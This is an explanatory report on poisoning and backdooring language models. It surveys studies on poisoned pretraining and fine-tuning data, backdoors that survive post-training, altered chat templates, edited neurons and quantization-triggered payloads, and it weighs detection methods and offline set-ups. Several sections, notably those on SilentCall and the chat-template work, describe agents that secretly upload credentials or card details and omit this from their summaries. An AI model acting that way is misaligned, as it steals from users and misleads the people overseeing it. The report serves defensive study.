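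An attack can also need far more than 250 poisoned texts. In a third test, the researchers gave Pythia models batches made up entirely of poisoned texts. The attack reached a high success rate after four batches, or about 4,000 texts. The amount of earlier clean training again made no difference, as the result was the same whether the model was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through pretraining.

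*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a theory based on a very simple network. Let $\pi$ be the poisoned share of the data and $\alpha$ the strength the trigger needs to work. If the network can only use features it already has, $\alpha$ grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$. If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, $\alpha$ grows as $\pi^{-1/4}$. When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second. The theory therefore explains why diluting the poison with clean data is a weak defence, but it doesn't predict that the number of poisoned documents needed stays strictly constant as the dataset grows. It also models a single artificial neuron, which is far simpler than a language model, so its results may not carry over.

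### Getting the documents into the training data

An attacker can easily write 250 documents, but Anthropic notes that getting them into a developer's dataset is harder. Souly and colleagues skipped this step by adding the poisoned documents to the training data themselves.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to poison training data. The first targets datasets that are only lists of web addresses, from which each user must download the content. If the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and serve different content. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images.

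The second attack uses Wikipedia, which publishes a downloadable copy of itself twice a month. The copying program visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given page, usually to within about half an hour, and edit the page just before then. The edit stays in the copy even though volunteers may soon remove it from the site. The researchers conservatively estimate that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of articles this way, far more than 250. They did not poison any data themselves, and they found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on the two datasets they checked. After they warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied, six adopted checks that detect changed files.

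Public comment sections are a third way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planted comments on real pages and followed them through the steps that turn a web crawl into training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. When the software extracted the text of those pages, 71.9% of the comments survived, and 5.5% of the extracted pages then passed the quality filters:

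$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

A random page thus has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final dataset, so an attacker would have to post roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 included. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

That estimate probably overstates an attacker's chances. Many sites have protections against automated comments, which the simulation couldn't detect. The planted comments also averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment ran to 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Some developers also have another model rewrite web text before training. In the simulation, rewriting removed gibberish payloads, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. An attack written in plausible prose is therefore harder to keep out than the one Souly and colleagues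 measured.

### Larger models and longer training

The largest model in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion weights. Commercial models are much larger, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds at larger sizes. This uncertainty matters less to people who run models at home, since many of their models are within the tested range.

For small models, training length is a bigger gap between the experiments and practice. Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because longer training makes a small model better and it takes no more compute to run. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used 100 billion tokens, which they put at about 5% of the full training run for OLMo, an open model family. The full run therefore had about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per weight for the 7-billion-weight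 version. Souly and colleagues used at most 40 tokens per weight, and only for their two smaller model sizes.

The 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens amount to about one per billion tokens. In a run of 2 trillion tokens, the same 250 would amount to one per 8 billion, with much more clean training in between. Doubling the data made no clear difference in the experiment, but no one has tested whether that holds for runs several times longer.

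### Fine-tuning on collected examples

Home users can't inspect a developer's pretraining data, but they can choose their own fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions only when the trigger was present, mixing poisoned examples into datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't.

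The researchers also fitted a formula to these results, with $n$ for the size of the dataset and $\beta$ for the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit equally well, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly the requirement grows with the size of the dataset.

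They found much the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the backdoor that switches to German, exceeding 80% success took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Training settings had a larger effect than dataset size. The learning rate controls how far each gradient step moves the weights, and lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

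A month later, a separate group found a similar threshold in *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Each poisoned example was a harmful question ending in a trigger word, and the only reply was "Sure". Beyond about 50 such examples, the models nearly always began their answer to a triggered question with "Sure", and often went on to give the harmful answer. GPT-3.5 mostly said "Sure" and stopped. A filter that looks only for harmful answers in the training data would miss these examples, although one that also checks the questions might catch them.

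People who fine-tune a local model on examples from forums, shared datasets or chat logs can't rely on volume to dilute a few bad ones. Spot checks also become less effective as the dataset grows, so a small dataset from known sources is safer than a large one from strangers. If 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, someone who reads 200 at random has an 87% chance of seeing at least one. If 100 of 100,000 are poisoned, the chance is 18%. Either way, the reader still has to recognise the example as poisoned.

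The payload in these tests is not much of a threat to someone who uses a model alone, because an attacker gains little if the model answers that person's harmful questions. The threat is greater if other people can use the model.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

A backdoor planted during pretraining has to survive post-training to affect a user. The first two studies, both from 2024, reached different conclusions about how likely that is.

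Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights and poisoned 0.1% of the data. They then trained the models on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training). Three of their four attacks survived both stages. In the first, a trigger made some models write gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. In the second, a trigger made models repeat the text of their prompt, including any private information in it. The third had no trigger and made models favour certain products or false claims. The fourth, which used a trigger to try to make models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after the two later training stages.

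Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish attack also survived post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or one million tokens, but wasn't clearly effective at a tenth of that rate. In the 250-document experiment, the attack failed with 168,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000. The threshold for this payload was therefore in a similar range in both studies.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), tested backdoors that made models write insecure code. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of answers) and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely,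 which hid the backdoor better. In one set-up, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the rate of insecure code after the trigger rose slightly during reinforcement learning, though this may have been noise.

The two studies inserted their backdoors differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on large amounts of malicious data, while Zhang and colleagues mixed a small share of malicious data into pretraining. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore better evidence about a model that someone has deliberately altered than about one that picked up poisoned documents from the web.

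Souly and colleagues found that continuing to pretrain Pythia on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. The clean training also stopped words similar to the trigger from setting off the backdoor, which made it harder to discover by accident. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came first, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

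Training aimed directly at the payload worked much faster. The researchers wrote examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant replies in English. A hundred of these cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and longer training brought it close to zero on Pythia. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but writing them required knowing that the payload was German, which a home user who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know.

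The harmful-request attack tested by Zhang and colleagues may have failed partly because safety training teaches a model to refuse such requests, whereas ordinary post-training is unlikely to correct gibberish after a made-up word. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effects of poisoning can also fade when later training doesn't cover the payload. Graf and colleagues poisoned pretraining data so that models would favour one company over another, then gave the models ordinary chat and safety training that had nothing to do with those companies. About 40% of the bias remained in the smallest model, which had 65 million weights, but less than 15% remained in the two largest, which had 709 million and 1.3 billion.

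An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a method that chooses the trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the model's weights in a similar direction to learning ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning on clean data should then be less likely to remove the backdoor.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

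Gibberish is a nuisance that the user notices at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that so few documents could teach a large model to steal data. Souly and colleagues agree that they tested a narrow set of behaviours and didn't demonstrate a complete attack that survives realistic post-training. More complex payloads seem to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in tool calls, reports that none took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned fine-tuning examples.

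The most direct test so far is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that write shell commands. They poisoned only the pretraining data. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change that script at any time, so the same command could do almost anything on the user's machine.

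The researchers tested two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, a delivered trigger that the attacker must put into the model's context, for instance through a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which is an ambient trigger on that company's computers. The table shows the results after all post-training, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

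| Model size (weights) | File path with the company's name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the rates look high. If the attempts are independent, 92.7% implies an average rate per attempt of at least 8%, and 10.5% implies at least 0.35%. Even these lower rates are serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never wrote the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

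Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate had been low straight after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. A developer who tested for the backdoor at that point could have missed it.

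The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some were sample conversations in which the assistant answered the trigger with the command, like those of Zhang and colleagues. Others were ordinary technical writing, such as manuals and forum answers, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 3.2% with the sample conversations and 92.7% with the technical writing. The technical writing is also harder to filter out because it has no chat format to search for.

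This attack used about 500,000 short documents, far more than the 250-document experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, with the rare string and the largest model. For 1.4% of requests, the command then appeared within 32 attempts. That figure comes from a single training run, and another run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so the two results are too noisy to show a trend. They do suggest that a few thousand documents can make a model occasionally produce a dangerous behaviour, though the effect is far weaker than the one 250 documents had in producing gibberish.

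Larger models were more vulnerable in every configuration, the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found for company preferences. The two studies differ in payload, trigger and post-training, so we can't tell from them how model size affects a backdoor's survival in general. Hu and colleagues also trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so we can't tell from their results whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data determines how well a backdoor of this kind works.

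## How a downloaded model can be altered before it reaches the user

An attacker can take a finished open-weight model, train a backdoor into it and upload the result. The attacker chooses every training example, can test the backdoor before release, and can start again if it doesn't work. Someone who instead plants poisoned documents on the web has little control over their effect, because the developer's filters may remove them and later training may weaken whatever the model learned from them.

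An outsider who poisons training data can reach more users than someone who publishes an altered model. If 250 poisoned documents get into a well-known developer's training data, the developer distributes the backdoor under its own name. The publisher of an altered model still has to persuade people to download it.

### Who handles a checkpoint

Developers usually release weights at full precision, in files too large for many home computers. Other people then make most of the smaller files that users run (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*). In April 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, held more than 1.8 million files in the GGUF format. Someone may also fine-tune a model before it reaches the user.

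| Who | What they normally do | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and releases the weights with a chat template | Training data, weights and template |
| Fine-tuner | Trains the released model further for some task, or merges several models | Weights and template |
| Converter | Stores the weights at lower precision and packs everything into one file | Weights, template and any system message in the package |
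| Hub | Stores, scans and serves the files | Any file it serves |

One person inside an organisation could also alter the model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lazare, veni foras* of employees who can write to a model's weights before release. *SilentCall* highlights the converters, because a backdoor added during conversion reaches the most local users.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for known malware and for code that would run when the file loads, but these scans don't test how a model behaves. GGUF files also carry no signature that links them to the original developer. A signature would let a user confirm who published a file and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the publisher was honest.

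People who fine-tune models can also be victims, since they often train on data that others collected. In *Trained to betray*, a post from Microsoft's security teams, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint can let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

### SilentCall: a theft the agent doesn't mention

*SilentCall*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the company Armada, shows how much a model's publisher can do with ordinary fine-tuning. The attack targets a user who runs a downloaded model as an agent with command-line access. The user checks every command at first, but after many correct results lets the agent run commands automatically and reads only its summary.

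The researchers had commercial models write about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks with shell commands. They used 3,181 of these for training and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the system message gives a date before 2026. In the poisoned version, the year is 2026, and the assistant issues one extra command that uploads the machine's environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys) to the attacker's online storage. The assistant's later replies are the same in both versions, so they describe only the work the user asked for.

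The team trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on both versions and tested them on new conversations from the same collection. The models issued the malicious command on at least 99.6% of requests when the year was set to 2026, and on at most 0.6% when it was set to an earlier year. In 95% to 97% of cases, the malicious command came alongside the command the user wanted, where a person skimming the log could easily miss it.

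When the models always picked their most likely next token, none of their replies mentioned the upload. At more random settings, fewer than 0.4% did. The models learned to leave it out from the training examples. The original 4- and 8-billion-weight models, when given a conversation that already contained the malicious command, mentioned it in more than 90% of their replies. An agent's summary is therefore poor evidence of what the agent did.

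Benchmark scores did little to reveal the poisoning either. On 18 standard tests, the average score of the poisoned 8-billion-weight models was within 0.6 points of the original's. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models fell by about 6 points, but a version trained only on the clean conversations fell by 7, so the drop came from the fine-tuning and not from the poison. Someone who expects a specialised model to lose some general ability would have no reason to find this drop suspicious.

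The year can act as a trigger without anyone typing it, since many harnesses put the date in the system message. A real attacker could choose a future year, so that neither the hub nor the first users would see the triggered behaviour in normal use.

### How much poison the attack needed

To test what determines whether the backdoor is installed, the researchers trained the smaller model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model issued the malicious command on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, but runs with about 1,000 or more often did. The poisoned share of the data predicted the outcome poorly, which agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for simpler payloads.

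The attack's success also depended on the random seed. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned examples and different seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical. An outsider gets only one try per training run, but a publisher can train several models and upload the one in which the attack works.

The clean examples keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models issued the malicious command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. With the fewest clean examples, the typical backdoored model issued the command on 94% of ordinary requests, so anyone watching its commands would catch it almost at once.

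The figure of 750 bad examples applies to one model, one payload and one training method. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post by the security company AISLE, cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 were enough to backdoor a code model. A dataset therefore isn't safe just because it contains fewer than 750 bad examples.

### Four ways to look for SilentCall

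The researchers tried four detection methods. For three of them, they compared the poisoned model with one fine-tuned in the same way on the clean conversations alone.

| Method | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The tool calls and the conversation | Caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Run ordinary requests at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise a malicious call | The malicious call appeared on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests, and never with the clean fine-tune |
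| Compare the weights with the original's | The original checkpoint and the recipe for a clean fine-tune | The poisoned weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as the clean fine-tune's |
| Run safety and truthfulness benchmarks | The benchmarks and the recipe for a clean fine-tune | No reliable difference |

The check on tool calls has two stages. First, a classifier with 66 million weights labels each call as safe, warning or critical, which takes about 29 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Critical calls then go to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding a language model with 2 billion weights reduced the false alarms to 1.73%. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would still trigger three or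 four false alarms a day.

A judge model that is too small can overrule correct warnings. One with 0.8 billion parameters let through two malicious uploads that the classifier had flagged. In both conversations, the user was asking about credentials for the same storage service, so the theft resembled what the user had asked for.

All 3,181 malicious calls in this test were the same command, so the perfect score shows only that the monitor recognises one blatant upload in thousands of different conversations. The test didn't measure how many other payloads the monitor would catch. A command that sends data to a service the user already works with, for example, might look harmless.

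Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At high settings, the payload, a malicious command, occasionally appears without its trigger. This test needs only the downloaded weights, so a home user could run it. But the researchers searched the output for the text of their own payload, which a home user wouldn't know. They suggest using the classifier to recognise unknown payloads but haven't tested this.

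Comparing weights requires training a second model by the publisher's recipe, which is work for a hub or a research team. A dishonest publisher can also misstate the recipe. The benchmarks failed to detect the backdoor because they measure average behaviour on ordinary requests, where the backdoor stays inactive.

### Kerkoporta: a trigger inside a file

In *Kerkoporta* (November 2026), Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues studied a harder target, coding agents that reason step by step and work through long tasks. Their trigger is a made-up keyword that reaches the model in a tool result, for instance as a file name in a directory listing or as text inside a file. The attacker therefore also has to get the keyword into the victim's files.

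The team built three payloads. One deletes the user's working folder, another sends every later command to the attacker, and the third opens a connection through which the attacker can control the machine. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights on about 2,400 solved coding tasks plus poisoned versions of some of them. They paired each poisoned task with a copy that lacked the trigger keyword and payload, which taught the model to behave normally when the keyword was absent.

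The researchers tested the models on held-out tasks similar to the training data, then on five real code repositories that were new to the models. The number of poisoned examples made a large difference only in the second test.

| Poisoned examples per 100 clean tasks | Success on familiar tasks | Success on new repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 86% to 100% | 33% to 63% |
| 50 | 86% to 100% | 84% to 95% |

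The lower rate corresponds to about 600 poisoned examples, fewer than any successful run in *SilentCall* used. Judging by the table, success on real projects might be lower than *SilentCall*'s 99.6%, because that figure comes from conversations written by the same process as the training data.

Fine-tuning made the models worse at coding, which could put users off. A short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks, repaired much of the damage. The 4-billion-weight model's score on one of two benchmarks, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoning, then rose to 35.6%. The attack's success rate on new repositories also rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. The 9-billion-weight model recovered less and stayed below its original scores on both benchmarks, mostly because it ran out of time more often.

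People have a reason to download a poisoned model if it performs better than the original. But the original had no extra reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that a poisoned model can beat a clean one given the same extra training.

Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models. Their attack took two stages of training and many poisoned examples, along with closely matched examples to keep the backdoor from activating when it shouldn't. The model's written reasoning also had to acknowledge the trigger and the payload. When the researchers left those acknowledgements out of the training examples, the attack's success rate on new repositories fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one. They didn't train a chat model for comparison, so their conclusion relies on earlier studies with simpler tasks. "Harder" here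 means more work for the attacker, and a publisher can do that work once for everyone who downloads the model.

When the model acknowledges the trigger in its reasoning, a victim who reads that reasoning has a chance to notice. That chance may not last. Syros and colleagues cite an August 2026 study in which Giorgio Severi and others poisoned a model while its visible reasoning looked harmless.

The backdoor also worked in harnesses that it wasn't trained on, though less reliably. In one comparison, the larger model's success rate was 91% in Claude Code, where it was trained, compared with 77% in Pi and 63% in Codex. In another experiment, the team tied the backdoor to a tool that only Claude Code offers. The larger model then carried out the attack in 95% of triggered trials with that tool present and in none without it, so a tester using a different harness would not have found the backdoor,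 even with the right keyword.

### Altered chat templates

An attacker who converts or repackages a model can change the chat template without changing the weights. In GGUF files, the template is a small program that runs each time the model receives a message. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to one such template. If a certain phrase appears in the latest user message, the altered template inserts a hidden instruction at the start of the context, before the user's own system message. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original template's.

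The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. In one test, an ordinary request for precision triggered a hidden instruction to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from about 90% to 15%. One model named the wrong profession when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become. In another test, the models put an attacker's web address in their answers about 90% of the time. The attack worked about equally well in four inference engines, including llama.cpp and Ollama.

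The attack also worked on agents. In a simulated online shop, it was triggered when a payment form appeared. In all four triggered trials, a browsing agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the attacker, then completed the purchase as normal. On the AgentDojo benchmark, two models carried out the attacker's action in 61% and 69% of triggered cases. A third, Qwen3-8B, did so in only 19%, often because its reasoning focused on the user's task or ran out of space. AgentDojo's defence of marking outside text made no difference, because the hidden instruction wasn't in that text.

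An attack through the chat template falls between prompt injection and training-data poisoning. The model follows an instruction in its context, as in prompt injection, but the instruction comes with the download and remains when the user removes all outside text. To distinguish this attack from a backdoor in the weights, the user can load the same weights with the developer's official template. If the behaviour stops, the template was the cause.

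The altered files passed Hugging Face's security scans. The team reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. Users can deal with this attack more easily than with any other in this section, because a template is readable text and comparing it with the official version exposes the added lines. Companies that customise their templates would also find many harmless differences, but a home user can just use the official template.

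### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also change a model's weights without retraining it. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B so that it stated one chosen falsehood, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. More recently, researchers have edited weights to insert whole commands.

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues edited single neurons, the small units inside each layer of a model. Each neuron has some weights that determine when it becomes active and others that determine which next tokens it makes more likely. Many neurons are dormant, meaning switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions. The researchers rewrote a few dormant neurons in the last layer, roughly one for each token of the payload. The first responds to the trigger and makes the payload's first token more likely,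 the second responds to that token and makes the next one more likely, and so on. The payload can be short, like the download command that Hu and colleagues used.

In an agent model with 8 billion weights, an attack changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 example conversations. The model then predicted the full payload in at least 98.8% of triggered cases and in no untriggered cases. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to alter. Editing six neurons made it produce the payload in 51.0% of cases with 23 examples and in 83.7% with about 2,400.

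The researchers measured these rates on recorded conversations, supplying the earlier payload tokens and checking whether the model predicted the next one. Success rates could differ in real use, where agents act freely. The edited Qwen model solved 37 of 88 command-line tasks and the original solved 41, a difference most users wouldn't notice.

The edits leave marks in the weights. A detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, without needing the original model for comparison. The researchers tested it only on edits made by their own method, and an attacker who knows about the detector might be able to evade it.

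AI systems can now do much of the work of altering a model. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents planted backdoors in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The agents ran each model on a small batch of inputs, planned the change and got most of their edits right on the first attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, came up with the central idea in February 2026.

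### Backdoors that depend on quantization or hardware

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to lower precision, can activate a backdoor. Many original values round to the same result. If a format kept one decimal place, 0.31 and 0.34 would both become 0.3. An attacker can therefore prepare a model that misbehaves after rounding, then adjust the full-precision weights until the unrounded model behaves well, while keeping every weight's rounded value the same.

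Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that a model can carry a backdoor that stays inactive until the model is quantized, and they later extended the attack to GGUF formats. The full-precision model behaves normally when tested, and the person who converts it may be honest. Users who convert a model themselves are protected from a dishonest converter but not from this attack. Testing the exact file they intend to run can reveal the backdoor, but it can miss one that also needs a trigger.

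An attacker could similarly exploit differences in hardware. Processors differ slightly in how they round intermediate results, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on two machines. In principle, an attacker could tune a model so that such a difference determines its answer. A model that passed a test on a hub's servers could then behave differently on a user's laptop.

### What an attack costs

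The computing cost of a backdoored fine-tune can be well under $100. In *SilentCall*, fine-tuning took 25 to 30 minutes on four A100s, a type of graphics card used in data centres. That is at most two card-hours, or $4 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The attacker also needs training conversations. The fine-tuning used 3,181 of them, each up to 4,096 tokens long:

$$3{,}181 \times 4{,}096 \approx 13 \text{ million tokens}$$

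If a commercial model costs $5 per million tokens, writing them comes to about $65, for a total near $70. This leaves out the attacker's time and any failed attempts. A round of reinforcement learning took up to three hours on five cards and added about $30, but it changed the attack's success rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

Syros and colleagues did their fine-tuning on a single A100, but their reinforcement learning took four A100s for the smaller model and four newer, more expensive cards for the larger one. They also needed a model with 122 billion weights to solve the training tasks first. Editing a few neurons takes much less computing than fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and changing a template takes almost none.

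An attacker may find it harder to attract users than to build the backdoor, because an altered model competes with the developer's own release and many legitimate conversions of it. According to *SilentCall*, however, fine-tuned models collect thousands of downloads with little scrutiny beyond their benchmark scores. Fogel and colleagues add that users treat a high download count as a sign of safety, so each download makes the file look more trustworthy to the next user.

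## What a controlled local environment blocks and what it leaves open

People who run a model on their own machine control what it reads and what its output can do, but not what happened to the weights before the download. Splitting both attacks into four steps makes it clearer how much protection this gives. At *entry*, the attacker's text gets into the context, or the attacker's training gets into the weights. At *activation*, the model follows the injected instruction or a trigger appears. At *action*, the output leads to something else, such as a tool call or a person's decision. At *exit*, the effect leaves the machine, for example as stolen data.

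An attack stops if the user cuts any link it needs, but not every attack needs all four. For example, one of the Kerkoporta payloads deletes the user's working folder, which requires no exit.

| Set-up and attack | Entry | Activation | Action | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline chat: injection | Only if the user pastes outside text | The model follows the pasted text | Text on the screen | Only through the user |
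| Offline chat: backdoor | Came with the download | Ambient trigger, or a delivered one that the user pastes | Text on the screen | Only through the user |
| Offline document assistant: injection | Any file from outside | The model follows text in the file | Text on the screen | Only through the user |
| Offline document assistant: backdoor | Came with the download | Ambient trigger, or a delivered one in a file | Text on the screen | Only through the user |
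| Connected agent: injection | Files, web pages, messages, tool results | The model follows text in any of them | Tool calls | The network, or the user |
| Connected agent: backdoor | Came with the download | Ambient trigger, or a delivered one in any outside text | Tool calls | The network, or the user |

Within each set-up, prompt injection and data poisoning differ only in how they enter and what activates them. A command that uploads private files does the same damage whether it comes from a planted email or from poisoned weights. Limits on actions and outgoing traffic therefore work against both attacks. Limits on what the model reads stop injections and triggers delivered by an attacker, but not triggers that arise in normal use.

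### What offline chat blocks

Prompt injection can't get into an offline chat if the user writes every word. But people also paste in text from elsewhere, such as a landlord's email, an error message or an example from a forum. That text becomes part of the user's own message, so training such as SecAlign doesn't help.

A backdoor is already in the downloaded file, but a chat window limits what it can do. A model trained to upload passwords with a shell command, like those in SilentCall, could at most print the command, because no harness would run it. The payload can harm an offline user only through that person's decisions, for instance by giving bad advice or writing insecure code. Someone who publishes an altered model usually can't tell who will download it, and agents offer more to steal, so many backdoors would probably achieve nothing in an offline chat.

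### Delivered and ambient triggers

Many of the triggers researchers have studied are rare patterns that an attacker deliberately puts in the model's context. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes one design, BadAgent, in which the trigger can appear in the user's input or in an agent's environment. Such a trigger has to reach the context by the same routes as an injection, so keeping outside text from the model also keeps out the trigger.

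A controlled local environment can't keep out an ambient trigger. Suppose a backdoor responds to the year 2027. The user could remove the date from the system message, but they would still type the year at the top of a letter to their landlord once 2027 begins. A trigger based on a company's name or a subject is even harder to avoid, because the user may need help with that company or subject.

An offline document assistant lets in delivered triggers along with the files, and they are harder to filter out than injections. A trigger doesn't have to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions may find nothing. Its position hardly matters either, according to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), which also found that words other than the original trigger could activate the backdoors it tested. Searching for one known string would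 therefore not be enough. (Souly and colleagues found that further clean training stopped similar words from working, so this varies between backdoors.)

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists backdoors that respond to sentence structure, writing style, or even text paraphrased by a specific model, rather than to particular words. A user might have a second model rewrite every document first. This would usually remove an odd trigger string, but it would supply the trigger if the backdoor responds to the second model's style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites others that respond to a set of short strings spread across a conversation, or that activate when the user fine-tunes the model, without the attacker having to send anything.

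A delivered trigger lets the attacker choose the moment and the victim, but someone has to get it to every target. An ambient trigger works on everyone who downloads the model, but this gives more people a chance to notice the strange behaviour and report it.

### How harm leaves a machine without a network

Ordinary local software doesn't seem to send conversations anywhere. Ibrahim and colleagues ran Ollama 205 times in an isolated network environment and saw no attempt to contact an outside address. A similar test of LM Studio found no prompts leaving the machine. With the network cut off, the model's output can leave the machine only if a person moves it.

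A controlled local environment does not stop users from acting on a model's advice elsewhere. If poisoned training data makes the model favour one company's backup software, the user may buy that software on another computer. The user may also type a web address from an altered chat template into a phone.

Files can leave an offline machine on a memory stick. Suppose a model writes a report as a web page and includes an image link to the attacker's server, with private text from the conversation in the address. The offline machine can't load the image, but when a colleague opens the report on a connected laptop, the browser requests the image and sends the private text to the attacker.

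Code is the most serious case, because people write it to run somewhere else. For example, a developer might build a clinic's booking site on a laptop with no network connection, helped by an open-weight model with no tools. The developer has copied a software library's documentation to the laptop for the model to read.

In the injection version of the attack, someone has added a line to that documentation asking for an extra diagnostic feature. The model includes the feature when it writes the login page. Nothing happens on the laptop, where the code is only text. On Friday the developer carries the code to a connected computer and publishes it on the clinic's server. The feature now runs on the same server as the patients' bookings, and anyone on the internet who knows about it can use it.

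Migdal's first test produced code of this kind. Besides the hidden feature, the prompt asked for code that would silently send a message to an outside address, but only if it detected signs of a production system, so the attacker would learn when the feature was live. This works even if the developer's laptop is offline, because the production server has a connection.

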